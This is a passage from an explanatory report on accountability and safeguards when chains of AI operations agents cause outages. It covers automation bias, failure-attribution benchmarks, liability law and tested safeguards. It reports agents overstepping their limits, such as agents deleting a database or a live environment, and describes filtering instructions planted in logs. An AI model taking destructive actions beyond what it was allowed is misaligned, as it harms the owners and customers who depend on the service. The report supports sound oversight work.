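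Warning people about a specific recommendation has shown more promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians who consulted ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in half the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The rating gave physicians new information as well as a reason to be careful, so it would help less with an error that all the models share.

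The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way. *Check the box!* cites other flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Adding an engineer's name to an approval form probably helps little if nothing else about the job changes.

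None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they have less to review. Indirect evidence suggests that they would, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts and the reviewers at He's company did not write more comments when their load doubled. An AI assistant does not necessarily lighten the load. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but those who used AI for review still had trouble with the volume. The paper suggests that teams turn to AI review because they are overloaded.

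### Reviewing the end of a chain

An engineer who reviews a single recommendation can check it against the evidence behind it. If the shop's diagnosing agent reports that the cache is too small, the engineer can open the same metrics and look for another cause. Suppose instead that the engineer approves only the last change in the chain, the cost agent's proposal to use a smaller machine. The request accurately shows a high bill and idle processors, but it leaves out the guess about the cache that led to the larger machine.

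Even a careful reviewer can catch far fewer errors when only the last step of a chain is visible. Suppose a chain has five steps, an error is equally likely at each, and the engineer reviewing it notices 60% of errors in any step whose evidence is visible. The engineer catches 60% of all errors when shown all five steps, but only 12% when shown just the last, unless an earlier error leaves a trace in the final request.

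Authority also becomes harder to judge as a request passes along the chain. When one of Anthropic's coding agents delegates a task to another, the instruction looks like a user's request, so the task seems fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still see that an agent, not the user, chose it. An engineer at the end of a chain has the same difficulty, because the request may come with a ticket number and an earlier approval, but neither shows whether anyone approved this particular change.

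A chain can also make a wrong recommendation look better supported than it is. One agent's guess may appear in several records by the time it reaches the engineer, as happened with the invented mailing list in the AI Village. The dermatology study suggests how much such apparent support can weaken a person's resistance to a wrong recommendation. Tracing the records back to the guess takes time, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

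Wrong recommendations are even harder to catch when there are many requests. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of multi-agent systems. If five agents each send an engineer 12 requests an hour, the engineer has one minute for each, which is enough time to read a request but not to reconstruct the decisions that led to it.

The engineer at the end does see the exact change about to take effect, which an earlier reviewer cannot. That engineer could therefore catch a stale approval, such as one for a 24-gigabyte cache on a machine that now has only 16 gigabytes, if the request shows the machine's size.

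## Who answers for the harm?

Suppose the online shop buys its agents from two suppliers. A monitoring company provides the diagnosing agent, which recommends a 24-gigabyte cache. A cloud company provides the deployment agent, which applies the new limit, and the cost agent, which later moves the database to a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. At noon the database runs out of memory and crashes. The shop is offline for six hours, and some customers lose orders they have paid for.

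Asking who is responsible can mean asking which step caused the crash, whose authority the agents acted under, or who must explain it and pay for it. Each question may have a different answer. The monitoring company's agent may have made the mistake, an engineer at the shop may have given the standing approval that let the change through, and the shop will probably have to refund its customers whatever its suppliers did.

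### Which step caused it?

Causal attribution means finding out which system and which step caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues list three ways it can fail when several agents are involved. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

Researchers test attribution methods by checking whether they can identify what went wrong from the log of a failed run. The best-known benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, which were answering questions that required web searches and files, not doing operations work. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest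 step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They spent about 84 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Logs often leave out what an agent read before it acted. The Who&When logs contain only the agents' outputs, and in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably use them to attribute at least 21% of the failures. They built a new set of 220 failures with complete records. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, their main method identified the step responsible for the failure in 17% of cases. This rose to 30% with everything visible, and to 33% when the method could also rerun the system from a suspect step. The method was given the correct answer to each task, which an engineer investigating an outage would not have. Without that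 answer, its accuracy with everything else visible fell from 30% to 26%.

Automated methods for tracing failures improved quickly after 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step uses earlier ones and traces the failure back through the map. In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films, and another agent overlooked one of the films while comparing two rankings, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The wrong number appears at the end of the log, but the method correctly traced the error to the comparison.

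In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) add a check on whether each agent used its source faithfully. The shop's deployment agent passes on an error if it was recommended 24 gigabytes and applies 24, but makes the error itself if it was recommended 2.4 and applies 24. Knowing only which steps were connected gave mixed results, while adding this check raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where they tested it.

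| Test | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, hand-built system only, Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, same hand-built system, Guo and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.9% |

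The highest scores come from failures that researchers created on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. The third and fifth rows of the table cover the same method applied to the same system, Magentic-One. The method found the right step in 81% of the runs with inserted errors but only 31% of those that failed naturally. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, and the benchmark's files could also reveal them. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted step was the only one that didn't match the system's own progress record. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing.

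A civil claimant in England or the United States normally has to show that their allegations are more likely true than not. Without other evidence, a method that names the right step 53% of the time would barely meet that standard, and one that is right 31% of the time would not.

### When experts disagree about the step

Low scores on natural failures partly reflect doubtful labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs. They disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another would accept either order. Language models sampled several times produced a similar range of answers, so the researchers argue that the older benchmark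 made models look worse at attribution than they are.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to reread 88 Who&When runs, compared its reading with the official labels, and checked 11 of the comparisons by hand. They found that in 37 runs the error had entered before the labelled step, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption. Using only a text search, they also found that the model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of the 58 runs of the hand-built system with an error. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels still attribute each of these failures to an agent.

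Who gets the blame also depends on how the decisive step is defined. The Who&When rule attributes the shop's crash to the earliest error whose correction would have prevented it, which could be the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later step if the agent at that step was responsible for catching the mistake and didn't. By that rule, the deployment agent is to blame if its job included checking the machine's memory. Two competent investigators could therefore agree on every fact in the log and still blame different suppliers.

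Attribution can be mechanical when the log is complete and the right answer is known. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* applies a rule to its chains of planner, executor and critic. It traces an error to the critic if the executor was right and the critic wrong, to the executor if the planner was right and the executor wrong, and otherwise to the planner. The rule works because each stage answers the same question, whereas the shop's agents each make a different decision, with no known right answer for any of them.

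### Harm with no decisive step

Either change would have been safe on its own, because the old machine could have held the larger cache and the smaller machine could have held the old one. AWS's October 2025 outage, which involved conventional automation, also came from individually sensible steps.

Some methods still name one step. When no single correction would prevent the failure, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce it most. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) instead grades every contributor, because two actions may each be enough to cause the harm, or somebody may have failed to act. It looks for the smallest set of actions whose removal would have averted the harm, if necessary while holding some other events fixed. An action's grade is 1 divided by the total number of actions in that set and events held fixed. If two commands would each have crashed the database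 alone, preventing the crash requires removing both, so each gets a grade of 1/2.

In the shop's case, removing either change would have prevented the crash, so the cache change and the move to a smaller machine each get a grade of 1. The grades measure how much the outcome depended on each action. They do not add up to 1 or set shares of the bill, and they do not show whether an action was wrong. Du and Chen therefore report four findings separately: whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. The cost agent could have caused the crash without breaching a duty if nobody had told it to check what the database needed.

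Du and Chen's method assumes that all influence between agents passes through a recorded channel. But the shop's cost agent reacted to a bill and idle processors, not to a message. As Du and Chen acknowledge, an auditor who works only from the record cannot see influence that passes through a shared environment.

An investigator can test a suspected cause by rerunning events without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about cause needs this kind of evidence, because no one can tell from a log alone whether an event caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the system to a saved moment, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue.

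Restoring the moment exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then compared the restored copies with the original run. At a 5% tool failure rate, the copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and at a 20% rate, they diverged in 20. Yet the copies agreed with one another every time, so an investigator who compared only copies would have trusted them. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. These tests used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final results were the same in every case. A replay of the shop's crash would also have to reproduce the customers' traffic and two suppliers' agents, and the companies that host language models may not offer exact replay.

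### Whose authority did it run under?

An accountable owner is the named person or organisation that must answer for what a system does. Even if the shop proves that the deployment agent made the fatal change, it still has to find out who authorised that agent. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the link between a system and its accountable owner can break.

Agents may share credentials. If the deployment agent and four engineers all use one service account, the database log shows that the account raised the cache limit but not which of them was using the account. At PocketOS, the token the agent used identified the company to Railway, its hosting provider, but did not show that the company wanted to delete the database.

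One agent may also serve several people. Suppose the shop's payments team and warehouse team both send tasks to the diagnosing agent, which uses a single identity for all of them. If the log does not record who requested each task, nobody can tell which team's request led to the cache recommendation. Some agents, such as Azure SRE Agent, can borrow a user's permissions. A log that recorded only the user's name would then make the agent's decision look like that person's.

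Finally, the agent may have its own identity that can't be traced to a responsible person. The engineer who set it up may have left the company, or the identity system may never have had a field for an owner. According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards already provide the technology to close all three gaps within one organisation, so a missing owner is usually a management failure.

The problem is harder between organisations, because each firm logs its own agents and may be unable to link its records to another firm's. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign its part of a shared log. A signature commits the signer to an account that the others can check, although it does not prove that an action happened.

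Even when everyone knows who owns an agent, the owner can dispute whether it had the authority to act. In an example from the same report, a buyer mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then notices and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer and the seller disagree about whether the deal binds the buyer, and the marketplace's dispute process may be the only practical remedy.

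### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described how computing obscures responsibility. One cause is the problem of many hands, a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done too little, or known too little, to seem blameworthy. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, weak safety engineering and the manufacturer's poor response to complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum also warned that people blame the computer, treat bugs as inevitable, and let software companies own their products without accepting liability.

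The problem of many hands is that too many people are candidates for blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some actions of a machine that learns, nobody meets the conditions for blame. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person knew the relevant facts and had some control over the outcome, but neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can predict everything it will do.

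This argument is stronger for a particular action than for a type of action. Perhaps nobody can predict that an agent will delete a certain environment on a certain day, but an operator who gives it permission to delete environments can foresee that it might delete one. The operator controls that permission, though not the reasoning that leads the agent to use it. A gap in responsibility is more plausible when harm comes from a combination of agents at different firms that no one firm could have tested.

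In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that the wrong person gets blamed when an automated system fails. Elish compared the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed operators who had been given misleading instrument readings. An engineer who approves the last change in a chain is in the same position if the request does not show the evidence behind it.

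One reply to all three is that organisations can decide in advance who will answer for harm. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose how to design, deploy and govern a technology and can arrange responsibility accordingly. Reid and colleagues recommend making system owners, control owners or the people with authority to approve accountable, so that accountability does not depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. They add that an AI cannot fill this role, because it cannot be sanctioned or made to answer for its actions.

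The reply works well for the duties to explain and to pay. A company can agree to compensate customers for anything its agents break, just as it pays for its employees' mistakes. The reply works less well for blame. If the shop names its database engineer as owner of the whole chain but gives that engineer no power to change the suppliers' agents, it has only decided in advance who will be blamed.

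### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer outage, in which its agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment, is a useful test of these theories. In a statement quoted by Neowin, Amazon blamed "user error" by an engineer whose role had "broader permissions than expected" and denied that AI autonomy was the cause.

The explanation identifies whose authority Kiro used, then uses that to settle both what caused the outage and who should answer for it. But the outage required both the engineer's permissions and Kiro's decision to delete, so each would get a grade of 1 on Du and Chen's scale.

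Nissenbaum's account fits the case well. If the Financial Times is right, some people at AWS let Kiro use engineers' permissions without the usual second approval, others built Kiro, and the engineer used the system they had set up. Elish's account fits too, since the company blamed the person closest to the tool. The words "than expected" support this reading, because an engineer who did not know how broad the role was lacked the knowledge that would justify most of the blame. If the engineer knew and ignored the risk, "user error" is a fairer description. Amazon has not published enough detail to show whether the engineer knew.

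Matthias's gap, by contrast, hardly appears, because AWS could foresee that a tool with permission to delete an environment might do so. Amazon also said it had introduced numerous safeguards after the incident, which suggests that the company could have prevented it. This inference bears on responsibility more than on legal fault, because US federal courts do not generally admit later safety measures as proof of negligence.

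Calling something "user error" also does little to settle who pays, because an employer is usually liable to outsiders for mistakes its employees make at work. The phrase matters most for the engineer's career and for Amazon's efforts to sell Kiro.

### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies in a chain can easily avoid this rule, because the company that produces a score can say it only advised, and the company that acts on it can say a person made the decision.

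The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this question in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the lender could not explain how the score was calculated and the agency, which could, would not have to.

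The SCHUFA ruling is the closest a high court has come to addressing cases where one system recommends an action and another party takes it. It means that a recommender cannot always escape the rules by leaving the last step to someone else, even a human. The ruling has limited reach in operations, though, because it covers decisions about people, and a change to a cache limit is not one. It would matter more if one agent scored customer accounts for fraud and another locked those with high scores, provided that losing the account had a serious enough effect on the customer. SCHUFA also concerned rights to information and human review, and did not decide who pays for an outage.

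### The AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and staying aware of automation bias. It is doubtful that such oversight works in practice. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

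Few operations agents are likely to qualify. The Act's list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, and its explanatory text cites fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that tunes an online shop's database is far from that, though one that controls a data centre's cooling could be closer, depending on whether its purpose is safety or only efficiency.

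The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. On the later timetable, the duty to keep records does not yet apply to these systems, although Du and Chen describe it as already in force. Even when that duty applies, the Act mainly lets regulators impose fines. It gives an injured person no separate right to compensation, but evidence that a company broke its duties could help in a claim under other law.

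### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including AI and cloud-based software. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

A claimant under the new rules does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Several provisions address the difficulties of a chain:

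- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption.
- In judging a defect, the court considers the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside this one, and of the product's ability to keep learning.
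- If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

The directive's limits exclude most operations failures. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded, as are lost sales on their own. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Those claims still depend on each country's law.

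### Britain and the United States

Britain has no general AI liability statute. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. The Law Commission began reviewing this law in 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a test for automated decisions, which is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". An engineer who approves requests without reading them might not satisfy that test, but the test applies only to significant decisions about people.

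Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving cars in advance. An authorised company answers for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way it drives. No comparable statute assigns responsibility for a chain of operations agents.

In the United States, most claims depend on state law. A California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so when several firms' systems form a chain, each firm may still blame another.

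Contracts often matter more than any of these rules. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved conventional automation, crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence. Such a claim can overcome a liability cap, but gross negligence is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

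### Three firms and one crash

Suppose the shop's crash happens in the EU in 2027, with agents that went on the market that year. The shop loses €300,000 in sales. The crash also permanently corrupts some photographs in the database, which customers had uploaded for printed albums.

| Firm | What it could be asked to prove | What it might answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring company | That the data supported its agent's diagnosis, and that the recommendation mentioned other possible causes | It only gave advice, and its terms told customers to review it |
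| Cloud company | That its deployment agent checked who was asking, and that its cost agent checked how much memory the database needed | It carried out a valid instruction, and the smaller machine matched the usage data |
| Shop | That it knew which changes it had approved, tested the agents together and kept working backups | It used both products as their makers intended |

A customer whose order was lost has the easiest claim. The customer's contract is with the shop, which must deliver the goods or refund the money regardless of which agent failed.

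The customer who lost photographs could also claim under data protection law if the shop was careless with personal data. The Court of Justice has ruled that the company in charge of the data must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The customer could also bring a product liability claim against the suppliers, because the photographs were private, but must first say which product was defective. The diagnosing agent was wrong, but a court might not expect such an agent to be right every time, since even the best ones misdiagnose many staged faults. The deployment agent followed its instructions, and the cost agent chose a machine that suited the figures available to it. The legal presumptions help only once the customer has shown that a defect in at least one of these products was likely.

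The suppliers might also respond that the shop itself is liable. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, takes on the maker's liability. If the shop's engineers had rewritten the diagnosing agent's instructions, the monitoring company could argue that the shop had substantially modified the product. Courts have not yet decided whether new plain-language instructions count as a substantial modification.

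The shop is in the weakest position, although its loss is the largest. As a company, it cannot use the directive, so it must rely on its contracts. Its suppliers hold the evidence it needs. The monitoring company has the readings and the agent's reasoning, and the cloud company has the record of the move to a smaller machine. Unless the contracts require both companies to keep and share these logs, the shop may have to sue before it can find out who was responsible.

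Suppose the shop gets the logs, and they show that both suppliers broke their contracts. If each contract limits damages to a year's fees, which are €20,000 for the monitoring company and €60,000 for the cloud company, the shop can recover at most €80,000 of its €300,000 loss. If the contracts also exclude lost sales, as many software contracts do, it may recover nothing.

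## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The online shop could recover little of its loss after the crash, so it has more to gain from preventing the next one. The evidence for safeguards varies in strength. Some have been tested directly in experiments, ideally by comparing results with and without the safeguard. Others are supported by production experience, meaning that a company uses them on live services and reports that they work, usually without a comparison. Some have only been recommended. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for practices that make agents reliable comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

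| Safeguard | Failure it is meant to stop | Best evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undo and retry | A failed repair leaves the service worse | Experiment (13 problems) | Only one agent can make changes at a time |
| Validated handoffs and closed lists of actions | An agent sends a malformed or dangerous request | Experiment (small) | Useful repairs may not be on the list |
| Fresh checks before acting | An agent uses a stale approval or authority it lacks | Production experience | Some approvals lapse and need renewing |
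| Limits on the rate of change | Automation removes too much at once | Production experience | Slower response to a real mass failure |
| Staged release with a fallback | A bad change reaches everyone | Production experience | Urgent updates arrive later |
| Second AI as checker | The first AI misses an error | Experiment (not in operations) | Extra time and false alarms |
| Review sorted by risk | A person overlooks a high-stakes change | Production experience | Wrong risk labels |
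| Planted errors | Reviewers stop reading and nobody notices | Experiment (coding tool) | Reviewers' time |
| Capacity limits for reviewers | Requests arrive faster than people can read them | Recommendation only | Changes wait |

### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe an operations system with four agents, which detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data. A lock ensures that only one agent changes the service at a time. Each attempt at a repair follows the same steps:

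1. The repair agent records the state of the service and its severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. The system saves the earlier state of each thing the agent changes on a stack, a list from which the newest item comes off first.
3. The system calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay.
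4. If the score is higher or the service has crashed, the undo agent works back through the stack until it has restored the original state.

The system then checks alerts, customer requests and the health of each component. If the fault remains, the repair agent can try another plan, up to nine times.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty software version. The score, where higher is worse, rises from 15 to 24 partway through and to 30 at the end, so the undo agent restores the state that scored 15. A good repair can also raise the score temporarily. Moving work off a machine raises it from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the system judges a repair only after its last command. Other agents don't see these intermediate states, but a live service's customers would be affected by them.

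This method works only if every change can be undone, so Stratus rejects destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested how much undo helps Stratus by removing it. They ran three versions of the system with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
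| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one. Retrying with undo also took less time and money than retrying without it. On another benchmark, ITBench, Stratus solved half of the 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarts that would not fix a lasting fault.

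Undo may matter less with stronger models. Clark and colleagues credit it for Stratus's 78.5% repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest in their tests. But Claude Code, a general coding agent without Stratus's undo system, reached 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added harmless disturbances, Stratus's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. Stratus's rate possibly fell because a passing disturbance can raise the severity score and make Stratus undo a good repair. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about undo than the test that removed it.

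### What undo cannot reverse

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever reverses the action must be able to do it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Lowering the shop's cache limit back to 8 gigabytes meets all three. PocketOS failed the second condition when an agent deleted its database, because only Railway, its hosting provider, could reach the surviving copies. Leaking a customer list fails the third, because restoring a backup doesn't undo what outsiders have seen.

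*Task-State Governance* (2026) lists deleted account archives and completed payments as irreversible. It has a separate group for actions that can only be compensated for, such as sending a mistaken notification, which can be followed by a cancellation message. Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026) describes a case where a payment service charges a customer but its reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent assumes the charge failed and retries, the customer may pay twice. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, rollback is the rarest capability in such systems, and rollback of outside effects like payments is rarer still.

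Undoing an agent's change can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file that another writer had since changed. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work. A merge kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row added afterwards, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

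Stratus uses its lock to avoid such conflicts among its own agents. The shop's capacity and cost agents are outside any such system, so they could resize the database machine during a repair unless both suppliers agreed to respect the same lock.

Restoring an earlier state does not correct the reasoning that led to the mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that resetting the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

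### Closed lists of actions

Barrak's tests provide only modest support for structured handoffs, which let an ordinary program reject a malformed request. A closed list of actions is stricter because the agent can choose only from operations that engineers have defined in advance.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built a security agent of this kind, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026). It can block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script. The agent chooses an action and supplies a target, such as an address, but never writes the command. A conventional program checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, inserts the target into a prepared command, and scans the result for dangerous patterns. The system also limits how many actions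 it takes in each cycle and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

A separate filter, itself a language model, looks for instructions that an attacker has planted in the logs. In a test on 200 hostile log entries and 1,000 harmless ones, adding the filter raised the share of hostile entries detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm (0.1% of the harmless entries). The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. These figures don't show how well the closed list limits the damage if an attack gets through.

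The test of the list itself was smaller, covering three staged attacks with 54 alerts. The agent proposed 41 actions, 36 of which correctly blocked the attacker's address. One was meant to kill a process but named the wrong kind of target, so the checking program would have rejected it. The other four blocked an address when the right response was to disable a stolen user account. The list allowed these four because they were valid requests, even though they were the wrong response.

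All 41 actions waited for manual approval and none took effect, so the study doesn't show how the system would perform on its own. The list includes deleting files, which is hard to reverse, but leaves out rolling back a configuration, which operations agents often need to do. Koutidis and colleagues say that adding such repairs would require a longer list or a person's approval.

### Checking again at the moment of action

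Rechecking the approval, the target machine and the requester's authority protects against stale approvals and confused deputies, but only if it happens just before the action. In AWS's October 2025 outage, an automated program's plan went out of date between the check and the change. Checking again before updating each endpoint would have narrowed this gap. To close it, the check and the change must be one operation, so that the system accepts a plan only if it is newer than the one in force at that instant. After the outage, AWS switched off this automation worldwide and said it would fix the timing flaw and add protections against incorrect plans before switching it back on.

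Google's actuation agent, Actus, already runs checks of this kind on live services, but the company does not report how many bad changes they have stopped. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say Google's agents should also have their own identities and receive access only when they need it, so that they never act with an engineer's standing permissions.

The checks take little time, but they can cancel approvals people have already given. If the cost agent moves the database while an approved cache change is waiting, the approval lapses and somebody has to wake the engineer again.

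### Limits on how much can change

Suppose a faulty health test reports that 12 of the shop's 20 web servers are broken. An agent that may remove only two servers every ten minutes leaves 18 running at first, which gives engineers time to notice the error. But if the 12 servers are broken, the same limit leaves ten of them receiving customers' requests.

AWS announced a limit of this kind after its health checker took healthy capacity out of service. The limit will restrict how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a move away from a zone. Because it applies to each load balancer, many of them acting on the same false signal could still remove a lot of capacity in total. AWS also said it would slow incoming work in one of its network systems based on queue length. AWS described both measures as plans in its post-mortem, so they do not yet count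 as production experience.

Malik describes limits already in use on a major cloud provider's network, which cap how often agents act and how many devices they affect at once. Before each repair, the system works out which customers would suffer if it went wrong and whether other equipment could take over. It blocks repairs that could affect too much and sends them to a person. If an agent fails too often on one type of incident, it automatically loses some autonomy for that type.

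Malik reports that no action affected more than the system had predicted and that there were no critical incidents. But Malik doesn't give the number of actions or compare the network with one that lacks the limits, so the paper can't show how much the limits contributed.

Google also has a manual "red button" that lets engineers pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw permission to act without approval across the company. Engineers can use it to stop a cascade only if someone recognises one in time.

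### Staged release and the last working configuration

In a staged release, a change first reaches a small share of customers and spreads further only if the service stays healthy. Cloudflare already released software this way but not changes to settings, which reached 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its November outage, another fast change to a setting broke 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes.

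Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company's new system, Snapstone, releases settings in stages, monitors the results and automatically reverses harmful changes. One service that runs customers' code now has separate copies for different groups of customers. New versions go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly.

Cloudflare also changed its software so that when it cannot read a configuration file, it keeps using the last one that worked. If no such file is available, each product either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced protection, or "fails closed", blocking it, depending on what engineers chose in advance. The product that caused the November outage fails open, because customers would rather lose bot detection than have their sites go down.

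The company says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since a file that crashes every server reading it would fail in the first stage. But the engineers designed the system to stop failures like these, and staged release is much weaker against harm that appears slowly. For example, the shop's larger cache could pass every stage while hiding the faulty query for weeks.

Delay also has a drawback, since releasing Cloudflare's bot-detection file more slowly leaves some customers with old defences for longer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary waiting periods to become a bottleneck as AI writes more code, and they recommend automated tests that check a service's health faster.

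### Making human review count

Sorting requests by risk lets people focus on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Google's system takes current conditions into account, so steering traffic away from a cluster may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk during a regional peak.

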